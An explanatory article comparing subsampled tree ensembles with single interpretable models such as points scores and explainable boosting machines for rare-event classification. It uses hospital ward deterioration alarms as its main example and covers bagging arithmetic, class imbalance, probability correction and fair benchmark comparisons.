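# Choosing between an ensemble of subsampled models and a single interpretable model for safety-relevant classification

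## The two kinds of classifier

A classifier sorts cases into groups, such as email into spam and wanted mail. When one of the groups means danger, designers can build the classifier as a subsampled ensemble or as a single interpretable model. A subsampled ensemble combines many models of the same kind by vote or average, with each model trained on a different random sample of the cases or input variables. A single interpretable model is one classifier whose own rule people can read and follow. The ensemble often predicts better, but the single model is easier to explain, check and correct.

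### A ward alarm in two versions

Patients on a general hospital ward sometimes get worse over a few hours, and an early warning gives staff time to treat them or move them to intensive care. *MEWS++* (Kia, Timsina and colleagues, 2020) describes an ensemble trained to give this warning, using records from a single New York centre. The ensemble is a random forest of 500 decision trees, too many for anyone to work through by hand. It uses vital signs, laboratory results and examination findings from the previous 24 hours to estimate the risk that the patient will die or need a higher level of care within six hours.

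They hoped to improve on the Modified Early Warning Score (MEWS), an alarm that a nurse can calculate by hand. The nurse gives 0 to 3 points for each of five observations (systolic blood pressure, pulse, breathing rate, temperature and level of consciousness), adds up the points, and calls for help if the total reaches a cut-off.

Most British hospitals use a score closely related to MEWS, and its whole rule fits on one chart in the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017). Suppose a patient is alert (0 points), breathes 22 times a minute (2), and has an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen (1), a systolic pressure of 105 (1), a pulse of 104 (1) and a normal temperature (0). The total of 5 calls for an urgent review, usually by a ward doctor or an acute-team nurse. If the patient became confused, the total would rise by 3 to 8, and a team with critical-care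 skills should come at once for any score of 7 or more. Kirby (2026), in *EDs to get new warning system to identify deteriorating health in children*, reported that emergency departments across England would begin using a similar score for children this winter.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Both alarms work in two steps. They first compute a score, a number that should be higher for more dangerous cases, and then compare it with a threshold. Kia and colleagues set the threshold at 2 points for MEWS and at 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, for the forest. They tested both on 102,066 bed movements, of which 3.4% ended in death or an unexpected move to a higher level of care. Scaled down to 10,000 movements, their results come to roughly these counts:

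| | Random forest | MEWS points score |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, alarm | 268 | 218 |
| Dangerous, no alarm (miss) | 72 | 122 |
| Safe, alarm (false alarm) | 2,019 | 3,265 |
| Safe, no alarm | 7,641 | 6,395 |

The detection rate, which medical papers call sensitivity, is the share of dangerous cases that set off the alarm. The forest detected 268 of 340, or 79%, and MEWS detected 64%. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe cases that set off the alarm, which was 21% for the forest and 34% for MEWS. A threshold and the two rates it gives are together called an operating point. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, so a detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

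The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is a common way to compare scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random dangerous case scores higher than a random safe one, with ties counting as half. Across the roughly 3.3 million pairs formed by the table's 340 dangerous and 9,660 safe cases, the forest scored the dangerous case higher in 88% and MEWS in 67%, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

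Most of the gap between the two columns seems to come from better information, so these figures do not isolate what an ensemble adds. The forest drew on 89 candidate variables and on trends over a day, while MEWS used five current readings and points that doctors had set by hand. About 8,800 patients appeared in both the training and the test data, which probably inflates the results of any model trained on them. When Kia and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine, which computes one long weighted sum, on the forest's data, it reached an AUROC of 87%, statistically indistinguishable from the forest's. The forest kept a clear lead on a measure that tracks how many alarms are genuine.

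An alarm of this sort is harder to judge than a spam filter because dangerous cases are rare. At the New York study's rate of 3.4%, a classifier that never raised an alarm would be right 96.6% of the time but useless. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages*, a study of messages sent to hospital staff, found a similar rate, with a deterioration event in 6,214 of 136,778 stays (4.5%). Rarity also makes false alarms outnumber genuine ones. Only about one forest alarm in nine was genuine, and one MEWS alarm in sixteen.

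The two errors also differ in the harm they do. A miss can lead to a death, while a false alarm takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, though the minutes add up. The Royal College of Physicians chose its trigger levels with both failures in view, since an oversensitive score would overwhelm the response teams and an insensitive one would fail to alert them. Someone also has to act on the alarms, and staff who hear too many false ones respond more slowly to the next. We call a task safety-relevant here when danger is rare, one error does more harm than the other, and a person must decide what to do about the alarm.

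### How to grow a forest

A decision tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions. The training program starts with all the training cases in one group, tries every variable at every possible cut-off, and keeps the question that best separates dangerous cases from safe ones. A common measure of how mixed a group is is Gini impurity, which equals 2*p*(1 − *p*) when a fraction *p* of the cases is dangerous. It is zero if the cases are all alike and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed.

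Suppose a group holds 50 dangerous and 50 safe cases, which gives it an impurity of 0.5. The question "Is the breathing rate above 24?" might split it into a group of 30 cases, 25 of them dangerous, and a group of 70 cases, also with 25 dangerous. Their impurities are 0.28 and 0.46, and the average, weighted by size, is 0.40. If no other question gives a lower average, the program keeps this one and repeats the search inside each new group. It stops at a preset depth or when the groups become too small. The final groups are the leaves of the tree. A new case receives the majority class of the leaf where it lands, or the proportion of dangerous cases in that leaf.

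This search is greedy, meaning it picks the best question now without checking whether a worse one would allow better questions later. Small changes in the data can therefore change an early question and everything below it, a sensitivity that ensembles make use of.

Bagging, short for "bootstrap aggregating", trains each tree on a fresh sample drawn with replacement from the *n* training cases, usually with *n* draws. Some cases are drawn more than once and others are never drawn. The chance that a given case is absent is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches 1/*e*, or about 37%, as *n* grows, so each tree learns from about 63% of the distinct cases. Subagging uses a smaller sample drawn without replacement, for instance half the cases. In both methods, every tree scores a new patient, and the ensemble takes the vote or the average.

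Trees grown on overlapping samples still tend to resemble one another. If breathing rate is the strongest predictor, most of them will split on it first. The statistician Leo Breiman (2001), who gave random forests their standard form, described the remedy of restricting each split to a few variables picked at random. A common default is the square root of the number of variables, which means four or five out of 20. When breathing rate is not among them, the tree has to separate the cases using another variable. A random forest combines bagging with this restriction.

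Boosting also combines many trees, but it builds them in sequence. The first tree makes rough predictions, each later tree learns to predict the errors that remain, and the final score is the sum of the trees' outputs. Some boosting programs also draw a random sample at each round, but every tree still depends on the ones before it. Deleting the tenth tree of a forest hardly changes the vote, while deleting the tenth tree of a boosted model leaves the later trees correcting errors in a sum that has since changed. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a recent ward alarm that uses boosted trees to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. Boosted models are ensembles and raise many of the same problems of explanation, but arguments about averaging independent samples do not automatically apply to them.

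### Models that people can read

A short decision tree is easy to read because each path from the top question to a leaf makes one sentence of the form "if this and this, then that". *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) shows a tree for predicting household income that four such sentences describe completely. A rule list is simpler still. It puts the sentences in order, and the first one that fits a case determines its class.

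A linear model multiplies each variable by a weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression then uses a standard formula to turn the sum into a probability. A points score like NEWS2 divides each variable into bands, gives each band a small whole number, and adds up those numbers. Adding lets mild signs accumulate, which a list of single-variable rules cannot do. The Royal College of Physicians points out that a patient can reach a dangerous total of 12 without any one reading being extreme enough to score 3 points.

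An additive model replaces the bands with a curve for each variable. Ghosh, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Predicting deterioration in general ward using early deterioration indicator*, built one with risk curves for heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate, oxygen saturation, temperature and age. The patient's score is the sum of the six values. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is also an additive model, with one curve per variable and some terms for pairs of variables, all of which a user can plot. Although an EBM is trained by boosting, the finished model is a sum of parts that people can read, so the training method alone does not determine whether a model is readable.

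People use "interpretable" in at least three senses, and much disagreement about these models comes from confusing those senses. In the strictest sense, a person can work through the whole model from inputs to answer, as a nurse does with NEWS2. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, call such models simulatable and include decision trees among them. In a weaker sense, a person only needs to be able to understand each part. Billa and colleagues call this decomposability and say that linear models and EBMs have it. For example, a doctor can inspect an EBM's curve for blood pressure and object to its shape, even if they can't add up forty curves in their head. Size matters in both senses. Although trees are classed as simulatable, a person could not in practice work through the whole of a tree with a thousand leaves.

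In the third sense, the model stays opaque and a second procedure explains its output afterwards. For their forest, Kia and colleagues propose listing the variables that mattered most for each patient. The list might include lactate for one patient and a blood-clotting measure instead for another. That may well help a doctor decide what to check first. But such explanations are approximations, as Billa and colleagues warn, and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. Here, "single interpretable model" covers only the first two senses.

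### Breiman's grades

The idea that designers must choose between accuracy and readability owes much to Breiman, who in 2001 gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. The A+ came partly from his experience in a study of delays in Colorado's criminal courts, when he put a large tree on an overhead projector and explained it to the assembled judges. One of the tree's questions identified District N as slow. On the way out, Breiman heard one judge tell another, "I knew those guys in District N were dragging their feet."

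Random forests, by contrast, got an A+ for prediction but an F for interpretability, because following how 100 trees arrived at a vote was what Breiman called "a Herculean task". Liu and colleagues count 32,000 rules in an ensemble of 500 trees that are six questions deep, with one rule per leaf and up to 64 leaves per tree. The New York forest allowed ten questions, so its 500 trees could hold as many as 512,000 rules.

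To grade prediction, Breiman compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forest made fewer errors on all ten. Using a forest instead of a single tree cut the error rate from 12.4% to 3.4% on recognising printed letters and from 5.9% to 2.9% on breast cancer, but only from 25.3% to 24.2% on diabetes. A hospital with data like the diabetes set would give up readability to classify about one more case in a hundred correctly.

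Breiman thought the dilemma could be resolved by aiming for predictive accuracy first, then trying to understand why the model works. That advice suits a statistician with time to study a finished model better than a doctor who has to respond to it quickly. The grades also rest on plain error rates, which count a miss and a false alarm as equal. On a ward, an alarm that never sounded would miss every case and still have an error rate of only 3.4%. The B applies only to the single greedy tree, and some researchers who have since tested newer additive models deny that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

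## Why averaging many subsampled models helps, and when it does not

In Breiman's experiments, replacing a single tree with a forest cut the error rate by nine percentage points on printed letters but by only about one on diabetes data. How much an ensemble can gain depends largely on how much a single model's predictions would change if it were trained on different data, and on how strongly the members' errors are correlated.

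### The variance of an average

Suppose a hospital trained the same kind of model several times, each time on data from a different year's patients. The models would give the same new patient slightly different scores. The spread of those scores around their mean is the variance, and the distance from that mean to the correct value is the bias. Expected squared error is the sum of the squared bias, the variance, and noise in the outcome that no model can predict.

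Averaging does nothing about bias, because the mean of many similarly trained members has the same expected value as one member. Any improvement has to come from variance. Let each of *B* members have variance *s*², and let every pair of members have correlation *r*. The variance of their sum is then *B* variances plus *B*(*B* − 1) covariances, each equal to *rs*². Dividing the sum by *B* divides its variance by *B*², which gives:

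variance of the average = [*Bs*² + *B*(*B* − 1)*rs*²] / *B*² = *rs*² + (1 − *r*)*s*²/*B*

Adding members shrinks only the second term. With *s*² = 1 and *r* = 0.4, the variance of the average is 0.4 + 0.6/10 = 0.46 for ten members and 0.406 for a hundred, and it stays above 0.4 however many members are added.

| Members | *r* = 0.05 | *r* = 0.4 | *r* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.145 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
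| 100 | 0.060 | 0.406 | 0.802 |
| Unlimited | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Trees grown on bootstrap samples typically have a correlation of 0.05 or lower, according to *Random Forests*, a chapter in the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman. That puts them in the most favourable column.

The *r* in the formula is the correlation between two members' scores for the same patient across imagined repeats of the whole exercise, each with new training data. It is easy to measure the correlation across patients instead, which is high for competent members because they all score very ill patients high and healthy ones low. That agreement does no harm. *r* equals the share of a member's variance that comes from the training data all members have in common, rather than from the random sample each member gets. Adding members reduces the variance from random sampling but not the variance from the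 shared data, such as the effect of a hospital having recorded an unusual winter.

### The arithmetic of votes

Majority voting follows the same pattern. If 11 models are each right 70% of the time and err independently, the chance that at least six are right is the sum of C(11, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹¹⁻ᵏ for *k* from 6 to 11, or about 92%. If all 11 always vote alike, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

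For an intermediate case, suppose that everyone copies one voter on 40% of questions and votes independently on the rest. The correlation between any two voters is then 0.4, and the majority is right 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 92% = 83% of the time. Even with thousands of voters, accuracy could not exceed 88%, because the majority would still be right on only 70% of the copied questions.

An ensemble can do well even when its individual voters are weak. Nobel (2021), in *Bagging and Boosting Decision Trees*, uses the example of 50 students taking a test with four options per question. On each question, a random 15 of them have some idea of the answer and the other 35 guess. If those 15 are right half the time, the correct option gets about 16 votes on average and each wrong one about 11. The class vote is therefore right much more often than a typical student, who is right about a third of the time.

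With only two options, though, majority voting makes the result worse if each voter is wrong more often than right. Eleven independent voters who are each right 40% of the time reach a correct majority only about 25% of the time. Breiman (1996) showed in *Bagging Predictors*, the paper that introduced bagging, that this can happen to classifiers. Suppose 90% of patients with certain readings deteriorate, and a tree grown on a random data set predicts deterioration for them 60% of the time. One tree is right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of these cases. A vote among many such trees always predicts deterioration and is right in 90%, the best result possible. But if each tree predicts deterioration only 40% of the time, one tree is right in 42% of cases and the vote in 10%. This second situation is more likely when dangerous cases are rare, because trees trained almost entirely on safe cases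 tend to predict "safe".

### Choosing the size of the subsample

Ensemble members trained on the same data are never fully independent, but subsampling makes them less alike. Two random halves of a data set share about half their cases, while two random tenths share only about a tenth. However, a member trained on a tenth of the cases has higher variance, and it may be too crude to pick up a real pattern, which adds bias that averaging will not remove.

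In *Analyzing Bagging*, Bühlmann and Yu (2002) worked out this trade between bias and variance. If each member is trained on *m* of the *n* cases, and the ensemble averages over all possible subsamples, its variance is at most *m*/*n* times that of one member, so an ensemble of half-samples has at most half a member's variance. Its bias is that of a single model trained on *m* cases.

Whether the ensemble beats one model trained on all the data depends on how much worse each member performs when trained on only half of it. For example, a plain average of *m* readings has variance σ²/*m*, where σ² is the variance of one reading. Halving the data doubles that variance and the bound halves it again, so the ensemble has the same variance as the single model. If a model's variance hardly changes when it loses half its data, the ensemble keeps almost the whole factor-of-two reduction.

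Bühlmann and Yu treat the subsample size *m* as a smoothing setting. Large subsamples give low bias and high variance, and small ones the reverse. If the subsample becomes a vanishing fraction of a growing data set, bias dominates. The usual default is half the data, which performs about as well as bagging in less than half the computing time. Bühlmann, in *Bagging, Boosting and Ensemble Methods*, recommends it to anyone who does not want to tune the size. *When does Subagging Work?* (Revelas, Boldea and Werker, 2024) cites a more general rule that subagging with a fraction *a* of the cases matches bagging with *a*/(1 − *a*) times *n* draws, so using half the cases matches ordinary bagging, which takes *n* draws. Statisticians have proved this rule for some simple estimators and supported it with simulations for trees.

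Subsampling half the data is not always best. Bühlmann and Yu needed larger subsamples for good accuracy on a set of only 214 glass samples. Subsamples can often be larger than half, at least when the aim is steadier predictions. Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026), in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*, found that an ensemble of small neural networks was about as stable when each member was trained on 95% of the data as when each was trained on 50%.

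Restricting the variables available to each split in a random forest involves a similar tradeoff. In the textbook's simulation, offering each split fewer variables lowered the correlation between trees but raised their bias. The increase in bias can be large when most variables are useless. If only two of 152 variables carry any information and each split considers 12 variables chosen at random, only about 15% of splits can use at least one of the two.

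### Why trees gain more than linear models

A tree is unstable largely because it splits cases at sharp cut-offs. For example, a patient with a breathing rate of 24 goes left and one with a rate of 25 goes right, but a few different training cases could have put the cut-off at 26.

Bühlmann and Yu analyze bagging with a rule that outputs 1 if the mean of *n* readings is at or below a cut-off and 0 otherwise. If the true mean lies exactly on the cut-off, the output is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1/4, and collecting more readings does not reduce it. The bagged version outputs the share of resamples whose mean is at or below the cut-off. With many readings, that share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so its variance is 1/12, a third as large. Bagging reduces the squared error when the cut-off is within about 2.3 standard errors of the true mean. Farther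 away, the original rule gives the same output nearly every time, and bagging only adds error.

Every split in a tree has an unstable zone like this around it, and the zones shrink slowly as data accumulate. The error in a cut-off's position falls with the cube root of the number of cases instead of the usual square root, so halving the error takes eight times as much data, not four. In simulations of a tree with a single split and 100 training cases, half-sample subagging cut the mean squared error by 59%. A deep tree has many such zones, so subagging can help it more.

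These results concern numerical predictions. Classification is harder to analyse, but experimental results are similar. When Breiman bagged classification trees on 11 data sets, error rates fell by 6% to 77%.

Breiman also simulated linear regression with 60 cases and 30 variables. When the model used only a handful of selected variables, the selection changed from sample to sample, and bagging usually helped. When it used all or nearly all 30, the fit was fairly stable and bagging made the predictions worse. Whether a model is linear is therefore only a rough guide to its stability, which also depends on how the model is built. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) reports that a least-squares model also becomes very unstable when the number of sampled cases is close to the number of sampled variables, and that bagging averages this instability away.

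A nonlinear model can also be stable if its predictions have no jumps. MARS (multivariate adaptive regression splines) builds its predictions from straight segments joined at kinks, and bagging barely improves it. On 330 daily ozone measurements from Los Angeles, Bühlmann and Yu found that an ensemble of trees did no better than one unbagged MARS model. An ensemble's large gain over a single tree may therefore mean only that the tree was a poor choice of single model.

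How much subagging helps also depends on tree size. In simulations by Revelas and colleagues, subagging improved on a single tree of the same size at every size, and it helped most when the trees had many splits. A single tree of the right size could beat an ensemble of oversized trees, but the ensemble was better when both had the right size. A fair comparison is therefore between a tuned tree and a tuned ensemble.

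Smoothing is probably not the whole explanation. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (2023) attributes the main stabilising effect to some samples leaving out highly influential records. With half-samples, each record is missing from about half the members, so it can sway only the other half. This helps if the record contains a typing error, though it could do harm if the record is the only example of an unusual but real danger.

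Subsampling also adds some randomness. Edelhertz and colleagues trained classifiers to predict cause of death from 6,115 interviews with relatives and carers of people who had died, and counted how often predictions changed when the training data changed. Leaving out a single interview changed 0.2% of one decision tree's predictions on average. For an ensemble of 500 subsampled trees, the figure was 1.3%, because averaging over 500 random subsamples only approximates averaging over all possible ones. But the ensemble was much more stable under a much larger change, a complete bootstrap resample of the data, which changed 12.5% of its predictions and 31.7% of the single tree's. This second test is closer to what happens when a hospital retrains its alarm on a new year's patients.

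### When the average is one readable model

An average of models is sometimes just another model of the same kind. Suppose member *b* of a linear ensemble computes the score

*a*ᵦ + *w*ᵦ₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ᵦₖ*x*ₖ

where the *x*s are the patient's readings. Adding up the scores of all *B* members and dividing by *B* gives

ā + w̄₁*x*₁ + … + w̄ₖ*x*ₖ

in which each barred number is the members' average. If half the members give breathing rate a weight of 0.10 and half give it 0.14, the combined model gives it 0.12. The designers can throw the members away and keep one list of weights.

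Averaging additive models also produces a single model of the same form. Each member's score is a constant plus a curve for every variable, *f*ᵦ₁(*x*₁) + … + *f*ᵦₖ(*x*ₖ), so the average score is a constant plus the average curve for each variable. Terms for pairs of variables average in the same way. The EBM relies on this property. *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (Liyanage and Thayasivam, 2025) describes how the training program fits several EBMs on different subsamples and averages their curves. Shallow trees produce these curves, so each curve has jumps that averaging smooths well. An EBM can therefore have much of the benefit of bagging and still be a single interpretable model.

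The collapsed model can still be bigger than its members. If ten linear members each select five different variables, the average could contain up to 50. Averaging points scores produces fractions of a point, which someone has to round before a nurse can add them up, and the rounded score is no longer exactly the average. Trees can grow much faster. Two trees with eight leaves each can always be merged by attaching a copy of the second to every leaf of the first, but the merged tree may have 64 leaves, and merging ten such trees could produce more than a billion.

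The members also can't be collapsed into a single logistic regression if they vote or average their probabilities. Logistic regression turns a score *z* into a probability using 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Suppose two members give one patient scores of 2 and 2, and another patient scores of 0 and 4. The average score is 2 for both patients, which corresponds to a probability of 88%. The average of the two probabilities is also 88% for the first patient, but for the second it is (50% + 98%)/2 = 74%. A reader would have to look at both members to see why the ensemble gives these patients different probabilities.

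Voting has the same effect. If one member raises the alarm for fast breathing, another for a fast pulse and a third for a high temperature, a majority vote raises the alarm when at least two of the three signs are present. No single weighted sum of the three readings reproduces that rule. Breiman's original method for classifiers was voting, and Bühlmann prefers averaging probabilities, but designers who want a single linear or additive model have to average the raw scores instead.

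### When dangerous cases are rare

Suppose a hospital has records of 50 dangerous cases and 50,000 safe ones. About nine in ten random subsamples of 100 records would contain no dangerous cases. Larger subsamples would include some, but so few that a tree trained to weight all errors equally might still classify every case as safe.

Balanced subsampling trains every member on all 50 dangerous cases and a different random 50 of the safe ones. A single model trained this way would leave out 49,950 safe patients. An ensemble of 200 members can use up to 200 × 50 = 10,000 safe patients, or about 9,100 if the members draw independently and some patients are drawn more than once. Each member trains quickly because it trains on only 100 cases.

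The alternative is to keep all the data and give errors on dangerous cases more weight. Mohammad (2025), in *How Ensemble Learning Balances Accuracy and Overfitting*, did this for card transactions, 0.17% of which were fraudulent. A weighted logistic regression caught more than 92% of the frauds, but a larger share of its alarms were false than with the best ensembles. Weighting also works for a single interpretable model, so the rarity of dangerous cases does not by itself require an ensemble.

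Balanced members all share the same 50 dangerous cases, so averaging cannot remove the variance that comes from those cases. For example, a very simple member's score might depend on the difference between the mean breathing rates of its dangerous and safe cases. If breathing rates vary equally in both groups, half the variance of that difference comes from the shared dangerous cases. The correlation *r* between members is then about 0.5, and averaging 200 members reduces the variance only to 0.5 + 0.5/200 of one member's, or about half. Reducing it much further would require more dangerous cases.

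A balanced sample also distorts the probabilities. Let β be the share of safe cases that each member keeps, here 50/50,000 = 0.001. Dropping the rest multiplies the odds of danger by 1/β, so the true odds are β times the odds the member reports. If *q* is the member's probability and *p* the corrected one, *p*/(1 − *p*) = β*q*/(1 − *q*), and solving for *p* gives

*p* = β*q* / (β*q* − *q* + 1)

A member's prediction of 50% corresponds to a true risk of 0.1%, the rate of dangerous cases in the records. A prediction of 90% corresponds to 0.9%, 99% to 9%, and 99.9% to 50%. Without the correction, staff would read a patient's 0.9% risk as 90%. The correction doesn't change how any one member ranks the patients, so that member's AUROC stays the same.

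An ensemble's risk estimate depends on whether the correction comes before or after averaging. Suppose two members give the same patient risks of 50% and 99.9%. Averaging first and then correcting gives 0.3%, while correcting each member first and then averaging gives 25%. If the members average their log-odds instead, which are the raw scores of a logistic model, the correction adds the constant log β, and both orders give 3%. In a tree, a leaf that contains only dangerous training cases gives *q* = 1, and the formula leaves it at 1 however rare the danger is. Designers should therefore compare the corrected probabilities with outcomes in a separate set of patients in whom danger is as rare as in practice.

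### Signs that the gain will be small

A nearly linear relationship between the readings and the danger is one early sign that an ensemble will add little. Mohammad estimated how linear the relationship was by dividing the accuracy of a support vector machine with a straight boundary by that of one with a curved boundary. On breast cancer data the ratio was 0.97, and logistic regression (97.0% accurate) did as well as a random forest (96.8%). On heart disease data the ratio was 0.82, and the forest was more accurate (85.9% to 81.4%). The study used only four data sets, so the ratio is a rough check and not a dependable cut-off. Kia and colleagues' ward study fits the same pattern, since its linear model matched the forest on AUROC.

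A dataset often has fewer distinct cases than rows. For example, 10,000 hourly readings might come from only 50 patients, with 200 readings each. If each model in the ensemble trains on a random half of the rows, every patient will almost certainly appear in every model's sample, so the models will share whatever is peculiar about those 50 people. Sampling whole patients instead of rows makes the models differ more, but it adds no information about patients outside the dataset.

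Designers can check for highly correlated members by plotting the ensemble's error against the number of members. If the curve is flat after two or three members, the members are making much the same mistakes. A bagged ensemble provides its own test data, because each case can be used to test the members that were not trained on it. Measured this way, a forest's error on the textbook's spam data levelled off at about 200 trees. This check also requires sampling all of a patient's readings together, since otherwise members will be tested on patients whose other readings they were trained on.

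Missing information is harder to spot, because it looks like ordinary error. If a patient is bleeding internally and no recorded reading has changed yet, every model in the ensemble will miss it, and so will any other model that uses the same readings. The diabetes data, with eight measurements for each of 768 women, may be an example. When Breiman bagged trees on these data in 1996, the error rate fell only from 25.3% to 23.9%. The best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison had reached 22.3%, and Breiman suspected this was close to the lowest error attainable. Three decades later, the best model in Mohammad's tests had an error rate of 21.9%, compared with 22.6% for logistic regression.

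## Measuring how much accuracy the interpretable model gives up

On the diabetes data, the best ensemble correctly classified about five more of the 768 women than logistic regression did, and Mohammad found no statistically significant difference between the leading models. Before a hospital gives up an interpretable model for a difference this small, it needs to find out whether the difference is real, and whether it comes from the models or from how they were compared.

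### Setting up a fair comparison

Both models should get the same variables, which the forest and the points score in the New York ward study did not. This includes derived variables, so if the forest gets the change in a patient's pulse over 24 hours, the readable model should get it too.

Both models should also use the same training patients and the same test patients. The designers choose settings and alarm thresholds on a separate validation set and use the test set only once, at the end. When data are scarce, they can rotate which patients are used for training, validation and testing. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, split each data set into five parts, tested on each part in turn, and chose the settings by three-fold cross-validation within the other four. No test case could therefore influence the settings of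 the model tested on it.

Tuning models with equal effort takes more work. For *TabArena*, a public leaderboard for models that predict from tables of data, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) tried most models with their default settings and 200 random alternatives, allowing up to an hour for each configuration. Where they could, they agreed on the range of settings with the model's developers.

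Uneven tuning can reverse the result of a comparison. The paper that introduced the IGANN, an additive model built from small neural networks, reported that it could beat the EBM. Billa and colleagues found the EBM stronger on numerical predictions, and they attribute the conflict to the earlier paper not allowing the EBM any pairwise terms. Studies have also disagreed about whether optimal trees, which a program finds by searching all trees of a given size, are more or less accurate than greedy trees, which it builds by choosing one question at a time. In *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?*, van der Linden, Vos and colleagues (2024) traced this disagreement mainly to whether the greedy trees had the same depth limit. One study compared greedy trees up to 30 questions deep with optimal trees that averaged no more than 3.4 leaves on any data set.

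A leaderboard score may also come from an ensemble rather than a single model. By default, Erickson and colleagues train eight copies of each conventional model on different parts of the training data and combine them. A hospital that will use a single interpretable model therefore has to test that model on its own.

A decision tree with default settings is a poor measure of how accurate interpretable models can be. Designers should also try a logistic regression with few variables, a points-based score, an explainable boosting machine (EBM) and an optimal decision tree, and choose among all five on the validation data. Choosing by test results would overstate the interpretable model's accuracy, because the best of five scores is partly luck.

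The designers should compare the two models at the false-alarm rate the ward intends to accept. If staff can tolerate false alarms for 5% of safe patients, the designers set each model's threshold to give that rate on the validation data and then compare detection rates. AUROC averages performance over every possible threshold, including many that no ward would use. Two models with the same AUROC can have different detection rates at the chosen false-alarm rate, since one may be better at ranking the obvious cases and the other at ranking the borderline ones.

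A random split puts patients from the same months into both training and test sets, but an alarm in use will be applied to next year's patients. The first version of TabArena covers only data for which a random split is suitable. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes BeyondArena, a newer collection of 142 data sets that includes splits by date and by group. A hospital can train on earlier years and test on the latest, or hold back a whole site for testing. If the ensemble's accuracy advantage shrinks on the later data, part of it came from patterns that did not last.

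### Is a gap of three points real?

Suppose an ensemble and a single model, each set to the same false-alarm rate, face a test set with 200 dangerous cases:

| | Single model alarms | Single model misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble alarms | 150 | 12 | 162 |
| Ensemble misses | 6 | 32 | 38 |
| Total | 156 | 44 | 200 |

The ensemble detects 81% and the single model 78%. The models agree on 182 cases, so only the other 18 provide evidence about which is better. If the models were equally good, each of those 18 would be as likely to favour one as the other. The chance that 12 or more would favour the ensemble is then the sum of C(18, *k*)/2¹⁸ for *k* from 12 to 18, which is 31,180/262,144, or 11.9%. The single model could also have come out ahead, so a two-sided test doubles this figure and gives *p* ≈ 0.24. Two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one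 time in four, so the three-point gap does not establish that the ensemble is better.

The test also has not shown that the gap is zero. With *b* = 12 and *c* = 6 disagreements among *n* = 200 cases, the standard error of the gap is √(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*)/*n*, or 2.1 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 7 points. If the hospital had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five points to get a readable model, it could not conclude from this test whether the loss was that small. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the two detection rates as coming from separate groups of patients would get a wider interval, about 8 points on either side instead of 4.

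A larger number of dangerous cases would make a real difference between the models easier to detect. If the true rates are 6% of dangerous cases caught only by the ensemble and 3% caught only by the single model, a test needs about 780 dangerous cases to have an 80% chance of reaching *p* < 0.05. At the New York study's rate of 3.4%, that means about 23,000 bed movements.

The designers should analyze the safe cases the same way, because thresholds that gave equal false-alarm rates on the validation data may give 5.0% and 5.8% on the test data. That difference would make the model that raises more alarms look better than it is. The coin-toss arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent, so the designers should count patients rather than readings.

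### What recent benchmarks found

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine-learning models on 20 data sets. After 68,500 training runs, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability on tabular data.

Krishnamoorthy's July 2026 comparison supports the same conclusion. It covers 40 data sets, including 24 real ones and 16 artificial ones that test how well models handle combinations of variables. LightGBM and XGBoost are boosted ensembles. RuleFit extracts rules from an ensemble and combines some of them in a weighted sum.

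| | Mean AUROC, all 40 | Mean AUROC, 24 real | Mean F1, 24 real | Mean components, all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.919 | 0.908 | 0.768 | 3,273 |
| LightGBM | 0.917 | 0.909 | 0.780 | 3,415 |
| XGBoost | 0.917 | 0.908 | 0.771 | 1,708 |
| RuleFit | 0.912 | 0.900 | 0.730 | 131 |

The EBM gave up essentially no AUROC, but it was not a small model. Its 3,273 components are the cells of its lookup tables, about as many as LightGBM has leaves. The count probably exaggerates how hard an EBM is to read, because a user sees a hundred cells as one curve, while leaves are spread across many trees. Still, nobody could work through such a model by hand. The RuleFit row is more relevant for anyone who needs a rule short enough to do that, but even that model has 131 terms, many with three or four conditions each, which makes it far longer than a ward chart.

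RuleFit trailed LightGBM by less than one point on AUROC but by five on F1, so AUROC alone is not enough to compare them. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of alarms that are genuine, so unlike AUROC, it depends on the threshold. Some of the F1 gap may come from poorly placed thresholds rather than worse ranking. Comparing the models at a fixed false-alarm rate would show whether it does.

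It is hard to know in advance which interpretable model to try. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets, though only seven of the methods and 79 of the data sets concerned classification. The EBM had a slight lead and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, did badly, but the other methods' results overlapped too much to rank. They still overlapped when the share of positive cases differed between training and test data by up to a factor of two. The researchers then trained another model to predict which method would do best on a given data set from features such as size, class balance and overlap between classes. For classification, it almost never beat guessing the average. The study included no ensembles, so it can't measure the accuracy gap, but it suggests that designers have to try several interpretable models.

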